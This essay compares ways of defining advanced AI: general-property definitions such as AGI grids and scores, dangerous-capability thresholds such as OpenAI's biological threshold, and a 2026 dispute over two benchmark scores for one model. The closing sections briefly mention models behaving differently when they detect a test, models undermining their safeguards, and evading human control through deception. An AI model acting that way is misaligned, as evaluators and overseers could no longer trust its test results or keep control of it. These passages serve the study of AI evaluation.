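# Defining advanced AI by general properties or by dangerous capabilities

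## What are the two kinds of definition?

"Advanced AI" is a loose term for artificial intelligence systems that are highly capable or could change society on a large scale. Researchers, companies and lawmakers use many narrower terms. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though its exact definition is disputed. "Superintelligence" means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, and a "frontier model" is one of the most capable models of its time. Some definitions of these terms describe general properties of the system, such as how general or autonomous it is, or how close it is to human performance. Others specify a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, regardless of what kind of system has it. The choice matters because a law, a company's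 safety policy or a ban applies only to the systems its definition covers.

In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), Matthijs Maas reviews the field's vocabulary. He calls a definition essence-based if it describes what kind of system the AI is, and risk-based if it describes what dangerous things the AI can do.

The two kinds of definition can classify the same model in opposite ways, as two hypothetical models show. The first, a generalist, drafts contracts, tutors students in physics, repairs spreadsheets and plans a house move, all about as well as a competent adult. It fails every test for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks or advising on weapons. The second, a toxin designer, only proposes new poisons, which it does better than expert chemists. It cannot hold a conversation or add up a bill.

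An essence-based definition, such as "AI that performs as broad a range of tasks as a human", covers the generalist but misses the toxin designer. A risk-based definition, such as "AI that can design new toxins", does the reverse. A regulator with only the essence-based definition would inspect the harmless generalist and leave the toxin designer unwatched. With only the risk-based definition, she would have no authority over the generalist, even if it took over half the country's office work. The toxin designer resembles some existing systems. Maas notes the argument that automated biological design tools, which are narrow systems, may already help people turn biological agents into weapons.

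Both definitions use "capability" in its everyday sense of something a system can do, whether or not anyone ever has it do so. The generalist counts as advanced because of its generality, which is the breadth of different tasks on which a system performs well. The toxin designer counts as advanced because it has a single critical capability, one that would by itself enable extreme harm or a major change in society, whatever kind of system has it.

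### Maas's four groups

Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms from academic papers, white papers, technical reports and public forums, and sorted them by the aspect of AI each one focuses on. Essence-based definitions, which cover terms such as AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, define AI by the expected form, architecture or design of the system. Risk-based definitions define it by critical capabilities, which for Maas extend beyond weapons and hacking to decisive legal, economic or political abilities.

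The last two groups in the scheme are development-based definitions and definitions based on sociotechnical change. Development-based definitions describe advanced AI by how engineers might build it, such as by training existing kinds of model with ever more computing power or by simulating a human brain in fine detail. Definitions based on sociotechnical change describe it by its effect on society as a whole, for example as a technology with an impact comparable to that of electricity.

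Maas uses "essence" to mean the general form of a system, and through most of his discussion he writes "form-centric" instead. He does not claim that AI has an inner nature which makes it what it is and which a good definition would uncover, though the word may suggest this to a reader with some philosophy. One term in the group does carry a philosophical thesis. "Strong AI", in its best-known sense, is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Most of the other terms carry no philosophical thesis. For example, someone can call a system AGI because it does a wide range of work at a human level and have no view on whether it thinks.

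The scheme sorts definitions rather than words, so one term can appear in two groups. Maas lists "frontier model" as risk-based where a writer defines it by dangerous capabilities, and as development-based where a writer defines it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The compute definitions also differ in where they draw the line. Maas quotes one with a suggested threshold of 10^26 FLOP and another with a suggested threshold of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is fifty times lower.

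### Proxies

A lawmaker who writes a compute figure into a rule uses it as an easily measured proxy for what the rule is really about. Maas warns that compute may be an "unstable proxy" because it may not track the capabilities that cause concern. For example, if its developers could train the toxin designer with little compute, on a small, specialised dataset, it would fall below a compute threshold.

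He calls the general failure governance misspecification. It happens when a rule targets some object or practice on the assumption that it tracks the goal, and the assumption is wrong from the start or later stops being true. Two of his examples come from outside AI. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that officials had to update it six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, but it banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

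Generality can also be a proxy. When a safety law applies to "general" AI, it is presumably because its drafters expect broad systems to be the dangerous ones, rather than because they object to breadth itself. In the invented pair, that expectation is wrong about both systems. A risk-based definition is more directly tied to the harm, but someone still has to choose tests that reveal the capability, and a test score is also a proxy for what a person could do with the system in the world.

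### Three reasons to define AI

Maas does not look for one best definition. He asks what a person wants the definition for, and separates three purposes.

The first purpose of a definition is to help build AI. Researchers need some agreement on what counts as AI research, the field's long-range goal and the steps that might lead there. They define AI from within the field, as a science, and Maas thinks that essence-based and development-based definitions serve them best. A laboratory that says it is working towards AGI is using the term this way, to name its goal.

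Others want to study what AI does to the world. They look from the outside at AI and the people who develop and maintain it, and ask who controls the chips, data and labour, which capabilities lead to which applications, and how those applications change behaviour. For this purpose, Maas recommends defining advanced AI by societal change or by critical capability.

Finally, a regulator needs a description that picks out the systems to which duties apply. Maas says that many kinds of definition could do this in principle, and that a highly technology-specific rule, for example, might benefit from a development-based one. In practice, he says, regulation usually does better with definitions based on societal impacts or capabilities.

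In practice, people do not keep to this allocation. Krafft and colleagues, whose findings Maas cites, found that AI researchers more often define AI by technical functionality, while definitions that stress human-like performance are more common among policymakers. Human-likeness belongs to the essence-based group, so policymakers lean towards the kind of definition that Maas would give to the builders. Krafft and colleagues suggest that this might prime policymakers to think of future threats. Maas adds that borrowing experts' terms may not fix the problem, because courts in many jurisdictions read a legal term by its widely shared ordinary meaning. A judge may not take "frontier AI" or "transformative AI" to mean what specialists mean by it.

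### Where the scheme comes from

Maas adapted his groups from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett. In *A Legal Definition of AI*, Schuett (2019) asked what a regulation of AI should apply to, which lawyers call its material scope. He advised lawmakers not to use the term "artificial intelligence" to define that scope, because he found every definition of the term too broad and too vague. He recommended that they instead decide which risk they want to reduce, identify which property of the system is responsible for that risk, and define that property precisely.

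In the journal version, *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, published in 2023, Schuett sorts the main sources of risk into three classes:

- *Technical approach*, or how the system is made. His example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward signals. Such a system may find ways to collect the reward without doing the task, or may be hard to interrupt safely.
- *Application*, or what people use the system for. Facial recognition raises questions of privacy and can work less well for some races or for one gender.
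- *Capability*, or what the system can do. A system that can act on its physical surroundings can injure people and damage property.

The 2019 draft makes the same division under slightly different names. In it, Schuett recommends combining elements, usually two to four. One of his sample rules would apply to reinforcement learning agents that can physically interact with their environment and make automated decisions. Each added element excludes some systems that do not need regulation. A legal text cannot use a capability alone, because it also has to specify what has that capability.

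Only Schuett's capability class appears more or less unchanged in Maas's scheme, as the risk-based group. The technical approach class is closest to Maas's development-based group. The application class has no counterpart in Maas's scheme, presumably because Maas was collecting terms for systems whose makers expect them to have no single application.

### What a legal definition has to do

Schuett also supplied the yardstick. Before judging any definition he set out what the law asks of all of them. The 2019 draft has five headings, the first of which covers two opposite faults. Maas counts those faults separately, which makes six requirements:

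- *Not over-inclusive.* A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation. A safety rule for all reinforcement learning would cover programs that play video games.
- *Not under-inclusive.* The opposite fault is to miss cases that do need regulation. A rule for systems that can physically interact with their surroundings would miss the toxin designer, which has no arms or wheels and does harm only through the person who makes what it proposes.
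- *Precise.* It must be possible to tell clearly whether a case falls under the definition, ideally by conditions that a system either meets or does not. "The automated identification of a person from a digital image or video", Schuett's definition of facial recognition, comes close. "Very capable AI" does not.
- *Understandable.* People without expert knowledge should at least in principle be able to apply it. Schuett defines an artificial neural network by its weighted links and activation function, and he doubts that the average judge could apply a definition of that sort today.
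- *Practicable.* Courts, authorities and companies should be able to decide a case with little effort, from information they normally have. The Turing test, in which a human judge tries to tell a computer from a person by exchanging text, fails here, since no court can stage one for every dispute.
- *Flexible.* The definition should outlast changes in technology without constant amendment. (The 2019 draft calls this permanence.) A rule that named the software library TensorFlow would be precise, but it would lapse as soon as developers moved to another library.

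According to Schuett, the requirements that a definition be inclusive, precise and understandable are legally binding in at least some jurisdictions. The treaties of the European Union forbid EU action that goes further than its objectives require, which counts against over-inclusive definitions. American courts can strike down a criminal statute so vague that people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning. Practicability and permanence are only good legislative practice. Precision and permanence also conflict, because the more concretely a rule names a technique, the sooner it goes out of date.

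Whether a definition is over- or under-inclusive depends on the goal. If the goal is to prevent poisonings, "AI that performs as broad a range of tasks as a human" is both, because it covers harmless general systems and misses a narrow system that designs toxins. The same definition might work fairly well if the goal is to prepare for the loss of office jobs. It is therefore hard to settle whether AGI is a good legal term without first saying what the law is for.

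### Four meanings of "risk-based"

"Risk-based" is the more confusing of Maas's two labels because other writers and the EU's AI Act use it differently. Maas calls a definition risk-based if it is based on critical capabilities. Schuett calls an approach risk-based if it starts from a risk and defines whatever causes it, which may be a technique, an application or a capability. A rule about reinforcement learning is therefore risk-based in Schuett's sense, but Maas would call a definition based on that technique development-based.

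The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as "high-risk" mainly by area of use. According to European Commission guidance, a system can qualify either because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because it has a listed use in a sensitive area. A filter can exclude some systems with listed uses. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the list, which includes uses in education and vocational training. The high-risk rules do not yet apply. They take effect in December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*.

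On this test the invented pair could change places again. The generalist would be high-risk if its provider offered it for one of the listed educational uses, barring the filter. The toxin designer would be high-risk only if it had a listed use of its own or came in by the product route. A talent for designing poisons is not what the test looks at. (The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.)

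In the remaining sense, risk is a quantity, which the Act defines in the European Commission's *Article 3* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, uses this sense to explain the law. Riskier applications face stricter rules, and a spam filter faces almost none. The Act has risk levels because harms differ in probability and severity, but its lists of products and uses determine which systems are high-risk.

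Risk in this quantitative sense depends on how a system is deployed as well as what it can do. If one copy of the toxin designer is on an offline machine in a guarded laboratory with three authorised users, and an identical copy is on a public website for anyone to download, a definition by critical capability treats the two alike. The worst harm that either could lead to is also the same, but harm is far more likely from the public copy.

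## How is advanced AI defined by its general properties?

Maas lists several dozen essence-based definitions in an appendix and groups them by the property that each one relies on.

### Six properties

"Strong AI" means a computer that, in the philosopher John Searle's words, "really is a mind", and there is no agreed test for this. Two machines could give the same answers to every question while only one of them understood anything.

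Autonomy is easier to observe. One definition in Maas's appendix describes autonomous artificial intelligence as "artificial intelligence that can adapt to external environmental challenges". Such a system need not be very clever, and the definition allows for animal-level autonomy. "Autonomous machine intelligence" is more demanding, because the machine must also act on its own objectives rather than on hard-wired programs or external rewards.

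Human-level AI is AI "capable of matching humans in every (or nearly every) sphere of intellectual activity". Another definition in the appendix, AI that can do approximately everything a human can do, can be read in two ways. Either the machine may take any amount of time and money, or it must be as cheap as a person and usable in the same situations. A machine that needs a month and a million dollars to write a good letter would meet the definition only on the first reading.

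The terms "general-purpose AI system" and "foundation model" describe how general a system is without comparing it to humans. A general-purpose AI system can accomplish "a range of distinct valuable tasks", including some it wasn't specifically trained for. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks. Both kinds of system already exist.

The term AGI adds human-level performance to the idea of generality. Maas found about twenty definitions, which differ in how much generality they require. One requires AI "capable of solving almost all tasks that humans can solve", while another requires only satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks. One differs from the rest by requiring a more accurate model of the world than a human has, at least in domains that matter for competition over resources.

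The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains. Another definition describes it as AI that "might be as much smarter than us as we are smarter than insects".

Leaving aside minds and autonomy, these terms mostly differ in how many tasks the system can do and how well it does them compared with people. Both seem measurable, and researchers have made two serious attempts to measure them.

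### The "Levels of AGI" grid

The earlier attempt came from Google DeepMind in September 2023. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) first criticized nine existing definitions. They rejected the Turing test because language models had passed some versions of it, and because in practice it mostly shows how easy it is to fool people. They set aside strong AI, which requires consciousness, because scientists do not agree on how to detect it. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term AGI in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, but they thought the success of language models suggested that a machine need not resemble a brain.

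"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper, is more favourable to OpenAI's charter than to some other definitions. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economic value is a possible measure, but some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and the law or public opinion may prevent a system from doing valuable work that it is capable of. The paper disagrees with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI because they were so general, on the grounds that a model can be general enough to attempt mathematics and still get it wrong too often to qualify.

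From these cases Morris and colleagues drew six principles. A definition of AGI should:

- describe what a system can do, whatever the process inside it;
- measure both generality and performance;
- require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical ones;
- count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it;
- use tasks that people value in real life;
- mark stages on the way to AGI as well as the end.

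"Capability" in the first principle has its everyday sense, so the result is still an essence-based definition. It takes the form of a grid:

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Online crowd work by humans |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
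| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

To place a chatbot on the grid, an assessor compares its performance on a range of cognitive tasks with that of adults who have the relevant skill. For a short essay in English, for example, the comparison excludes people who cannot write English. The chatbot's general level is the one it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on a few. *Levels of AGI* estimated that in 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so it classified them as Emerging AGI.

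A system's place in the grid depends heavily on the comparison group. The invented generalist from the previous section drafts contracts as well as a competent adult. That is impressive measured against everyone, but the grid compares it with people who know how to draft contracts, and it might fall below the 50th percentile of that group. The toxin designer belongs high in the narrow column because it beats expert chemists at its one task.

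The grid helps compare rival definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues assign Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition to the Emerging level, most traditional definitions to Competent, and the one in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional. People who seem to disagree about whether AGI exists may only mean different levels of it. But the grid does not specify which tasks to test. Morris and colleagues called their own placements approximate and wrote that a clear classification would need a standard set of tests, which did not exist.

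### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies a list of tasks and counts a system as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". Its idea of versatility comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities. Psychologists built this map over a century by giving people many different tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and each of those into narrower ones.

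The authors adapted this map into ten domains and gave each a weight of 10%. A system that passes everything scores 100% and is AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (maximum 10% each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
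| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
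| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy text or react to a signal quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain's weight is divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) is worth 4%, deduction and understanding what other people know are worth 2% each, and planning and adapting to an unstated rule are worth 1% each. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people know, half marks for induction and none for adaptation, for a total of 7%.

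The paper bases these numbers on task descriptions and examples rather than a fixed exam. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the questions in advance, but two graders can arrive at different scores.

The total depends on the weights, which the paper describes as one choice among many. If long-term memory storage counted double, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to about 52%. If the three most school-like domains (knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) counted double, it would rise to about 66%. GPT-4 would score well below GPT-5 in both cases.

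Adding up the domain scores is a more questionable choice. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but a sum lets high scores make up for low ones. If they had multiplied the ten scores instead, GPT-5 would have received zero, because it cannot store new memories. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total.

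They also warn about what they call capability contortions, in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness elsewhere. One example is feeding a model very long texts so that it can look up what it cannot remember. They think this works poorly for tasks that build up over days or weeks, and that it makes models look more general than they are.

In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a later paper that needed scores for each domain, took them from the same 2025 table. The figure of 57% is therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026. ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* (Korean for "artificial general intelligence is coming in 2028") reported a forecast by Adam Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. He put the chance of a model scoring 95% or more at 50%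 by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the argument over whether it was AGI soon centred on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The AI is given small games it has never seen, without instructions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Human testers solve essentially all of the games. On the day of Astra's release, the foundation published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

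The difference came from the harness, the software around a model. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, a harness assembles the model's instructions, gives it tools, manages its memory and handles errors. Memory made the difference here. A language model does not store its earlier moves by itself. The harness sends it a new request for each move, and any record of earlier moves must be in that request.

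ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. For example, a model might work out on its twelfth move that blue tiles open doors, after ruling out two other theories. On the Standard harness, it will have that finding on move thirteen only if it wrote it down, and it may waste moves retesting the theories it had ruled out. With the Provider Adapter, it still has all of that reasoning.

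More computing effort does not explain the higher score. According to ARC Prize, the 99.9% run cost $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost $26,000. The 62.7% run also used the model's maximum reasoning setting, while the 99.9% run used a lower one, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*.

OpenAI claimed on its launch page that Astra had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3, citing the 99.9% score. News coverage then compared this score with the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's earlier reporting, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous jump from Sol's 7.8%.

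OpenAI has a reasonable case for its preferred harness. Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model got past the first level on the official harness. Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed. A person playing the game would not lose her train of thought after every move, so it seems odd to make a machine do so and call the result a measure of its intelligence. The adapter also manages context, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026), and is specific to OpenAI's models rather than to the games.

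The Standard harness is for comparing models from several companies, which have to be tested under the same conditions. A harness built around one company's model does not provide those conditions. Anyone who claims generality also has to say whether they mean the model alone or the model with its memory software. Most definitions of AGI refer to "systems", which seems to allow the software. But then the claim applies to the combination, and a customer who runs the same model in a different harness may not get the same abilities.

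Even the higher score would not establish AGI by most of the definitions above. TNW reports that ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and that its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the foundation makes no such claim because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and rule-bound. The benchmark also covers a small part of what the 2025 definition requires. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC-AGI challenge under on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth 10% of their score. Astra could do that part perfectly and still lack other abilities, such as remembering a film from the previous weekend.

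People nevertheless drew very different conclusions from the same evidence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might look back on AGI as having arrived "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". According to Diario TI, the research firm Forrester called Astra an early form of competent AGI, while conceding that it retains what it learns for only one session. The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence was not yet enough.

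OpenAI's own charter, which sets the standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, might have given a clearer answer, but the results are mixed. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. These scores are strong, but they hardly show that Astra meets the charter's standard.

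### Is the vocabulary too vague to use?

The trouble starts with "AI" itself. Schuett measured existing definitions of the term against his six requirements for a legal definition:

| Requirement | Do definitions of "AI" meet it? |
|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No |
| Precise | No |
| Understandable | Debatable |
| Practicable | Debatable |
| Flexible | Yes |

A definition such as "machines that achieve goals in the world" covers programs that play games, which need no regulation. It also excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails to achieve its goals, even though it is more dangerous than one that works. Many definitions are also imprecise because they compare machines with human intelligence, which is itself disputed, or replace "intelligence" with "goal" or "rational", which are no clearer. Flexibility is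 the only criterion the definitions clearly meet, since some of them have survived for decades.

Schuett admits that his scoring is subjective. He also considers the objection that courts routinely apply vague words. He replies that vagueness comes in degrees and "AI" is very vague, and that leaving the matter to courts only changes who has to solve it. He did not score AGI in the same way, but he doubts that anyone can define its generality precisely enough for law.

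The 2025 score partly improves on this. It is more precise because it replaces "intelligence" with a list of tasks, and it does not depend on any technique. But a court could not easily have a model graded by hand in ten domains, and it would have to decide whose grades to accept. As a safety rule, the score would still cover some systems that are not dangerous and miss some that are, like other definitions based on human-level breadth.

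Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that better tests will not end the dispute at all. The argument borrows from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that some concepts in politics, art and morality are "essentially contested". Competent speakers never stop disagreeing about how to apply them, because these words praise or judge as well as describe. "General intelligence" has several of the marks Gallie listed: it expresses approval, it has many parts, new cases can change it, and rival camps know that others use it differently. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether it has all of them, in particular a shared example that every camp accepts as the model. (Human beings are the obvious candidate, since most of the definitions compare machines with people.)

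Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of five ways of measuring AGI, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The DeepMind levels, the 2025 score and a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and the economic definition could not be applied without data on whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones writes that the levels, the score and the learning-based definition measure three different quantities.

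One author both chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the exercise illustrates the argument more than it tests it. Still, the Astra episode fits the prediction quite well. Scores on a hard benchmark rose steeply, yet commentators continued to disagree, partly about the harness but mostly about what would count as advanced AI.

Maas had already answered the general worry in 2023, noting that environmental policy and energy policy are meaningful even though people disagree about what "the environment" and "energy" include. This seems right, but it only supports using "AGI" the way "environment" is used, to name a field in which people argue, set aims and found ministries. A law that limits what a factory may release into a river usually names the substances and the amounts. AGI would need a similarly specific definition to trigger a legal duty, and Maas says that broad terms of this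 kind make it harder to write obligations that cover the right cases.

### What the terms are good for

Maas also describes the advantages of using essence-based terms in policy. The public has heard of AGI and superintelligence, the leading laboratories use both words, and properties such as autonomy are easy to grasp without technical training. One drawback Maas lists is that many people associate the words with particular views about whether and how to build such systems. The vocabulary also keeps changing. "Strong AI" dominated the early philosophical debates but is now less common than AGI. Familiar terms help to start a public discussion, but familiarity is a poor guide for choosing terms when drafting policy, because a word that people recognise but understand differently is harder to apply than an unfamiliar one with a fixed meaning.

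Definitions based on general properties also direct attention to systems that do not exist yet, so policymakers need not wait for the latest release or accident. Maas adds that this is a benefit only if such systems are feasible and fairly near. The term AGI may delay action if officials regard it as science fiction. If they regard AGI as inevitable, they may plan for living with it without asking whether anyone should build it. The first risk has probably shrunk since 2023 and the second has probably grown, because the president of a leading laboratory now talks about AGI in the past tense.

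Public scrutiny is the benefit that holds up best against the objections. Laboratories have said that they are trying to build AGI, and the public can ask whether it wants them to, even if it doubts that they will succeed. People can hold a company to its own definition, even an imprecise one. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, so anyone can compare the charter with Brockman's remark and ask what share of economically valuable work Astra does better than people. Such questions are also useful because a vague term gives a company some room to declare success or postpone it to suit its interests.

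Finally, essence-based terms do not depend on technique. A rule for AGI would apply whether engineers built it by training ever larger language models or by a method nobody has thought of yet. But a regulator could not go by how a system was made and would have to test what it can do. Maas doubts that the common tests measure progress towards flexible, general systems, and the two scores for Astra show that results can also depend on the testing software. He adds that tests for specific capabilities have problems of their own.

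Maas's most serious objection is that general terms may not capture what matters for safety. Harm can come from a system that is not fully general, or from an ability that no human has. Regulators who wait for "real AGI" may keep expecting it soon and never recognise it in a product already on sale. For policymakers who still want an essence-based term, he recommends "general-purpose AI system" or "foundation model". Such systems already exist, and neither term sets an upper limit on what they can do, though neither would cover the toxin designer.

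## How is advanced AI defined by a dangerous capability?

To define advanced AI by a dangerous capability, a drafter starts by choosing a harm to prevent. She then writes a threat model, which describes how an AI capability could lead to that harm, either through an actor who uses the system or through the system's own actions. She identifies the step that AI would make possible and sets a capability threshold, which is how capable a model must be to make that step possible. Finally, she picks a test that shows whether a model has reached the threshold and a safeguard that applies once it has.

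### A biological threshold, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for deciding when a model needs extra protection. It covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One such harm is a terrorist attack in which a group without state backing uses a known biological agent.

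The threat model centres on a novice, someone with a basic technical background in a relevant field but no expertise in weapons. This person would have to learn a method, obtain materials, get the laboratory work right and release the result. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

- *Plausible.* There is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
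- *Measurable.* Tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe.* The threat model ends in harm on the scale just described.
- *Net new.* People could not already cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of, say, 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable.* The harm is immediate, or no feasible measure could undo it.

Textbooks and journals already describe a good deal of the science, and a chatbot cannot supply materials or equipment. A novice is more likely to lack an experienced colleague to ask when a procedure fails and the instructions do not explain why. OpenAI's description of the category includes both expert knowledge and help with laboratory work. A model that could give such help would let a group that had failed to recruit a trained biologist proceed without one.

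A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for this if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. "Counterfactual" limits the threshold to uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the AI than with the other means they have. If 2 novices in 100 would succeed with the tools of 2021 and 10 in 100 with the model, the model raises the success rate fivefold. Whether that is "meaningful" is a matter of judgement, because the threshold gives no number. The fixed year also matters, because if the comparison were with last month's tools, including chatbots, each new model might look only slightly more helpful than the one before and never reach the threshold.

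The quickest way to test for this threshold is to ask the model written questions about laboratory problems. A slower but more direct way is to give novices real laboratory tasks, with and without the model. OpenAI combines quick evaluations, which it can repeat for frequent releases, with occasional deeper studies to check them. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework does not describe the tests in detail, so an outsider who reads the threshold may not know what result would cross it. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which would make a low score poor evidence of low capability.

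The last step is to require safeguards. A model that reaches High in biology needs strong security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before OpenAI can release it outside the company.

OpenAI has a higher level, "Critical", with different threat models. A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention when connected to tools and equipment. Because the threat models differ, a system might reach Critical without reaching High. The toxin designer would probably stay below High because it cannot explain how to make what it proposes, which limits its help to a novice. But an expert could use its proposals, and if one of them were dangerous enough, the system might count as Critical.

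### The origins of the approach

Two groups of researchers set out the main ideas in 2023. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers need two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model can do, for example in hacking or in manipulating people. Alignment evaluations measure how inclined it is to use its abilities to cause harm. A model's skill at hacking doesn't determine whether it will attack anyone unprompted. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to use both results to decide whether to train or release a model and how tightly to secure it, and to keep policymakers informed.

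A capability threshold depends only on what a system can do. This is reasonable if the worry is misuse, because the person misusing the system supplies the bad intention. It is less adequate when the harm would come from the system's own actions, since a capable system with no inclination to cause harm is a much smaller threat. OpenAI partly allows for this in its framework by studying whether models tend to undermine their safeguards, as well as whether they can.

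Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, turned the idea into a definition. For them, frontier AI models are highly capable foundation models that could have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". They gave four examples:

- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons;
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each individual, with little instruction;
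- causing catastrophic harm through unprecedented hacking ability;
- evading human control through deception.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote "could have" because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and because some of the practices they proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Their definition excludes narrow models, so it would not cover the toxin designer, although they knew of a real system much like it. Researchers had used a narrow drug-discovery system to search for highly toxic molecules, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be at least as toxic. Anderljung and colleagues thought that more targeted rules should deal with such systems. Anyone who builds one intends or at least foresees the harm, which makes them easier to hold liable.

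Their examples of risk levels in biology show how they would separate dangerous models from harmless ones. A chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions and some high-school ones poses no severe risk. An assistant that reads and synthesises the scientific literature as well as a person, but has no new insights, leaves significant uncertainty about its risk. One that helps create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, needs strong safeguards before release. The developer should not release an assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 and order its manufacture by itself.

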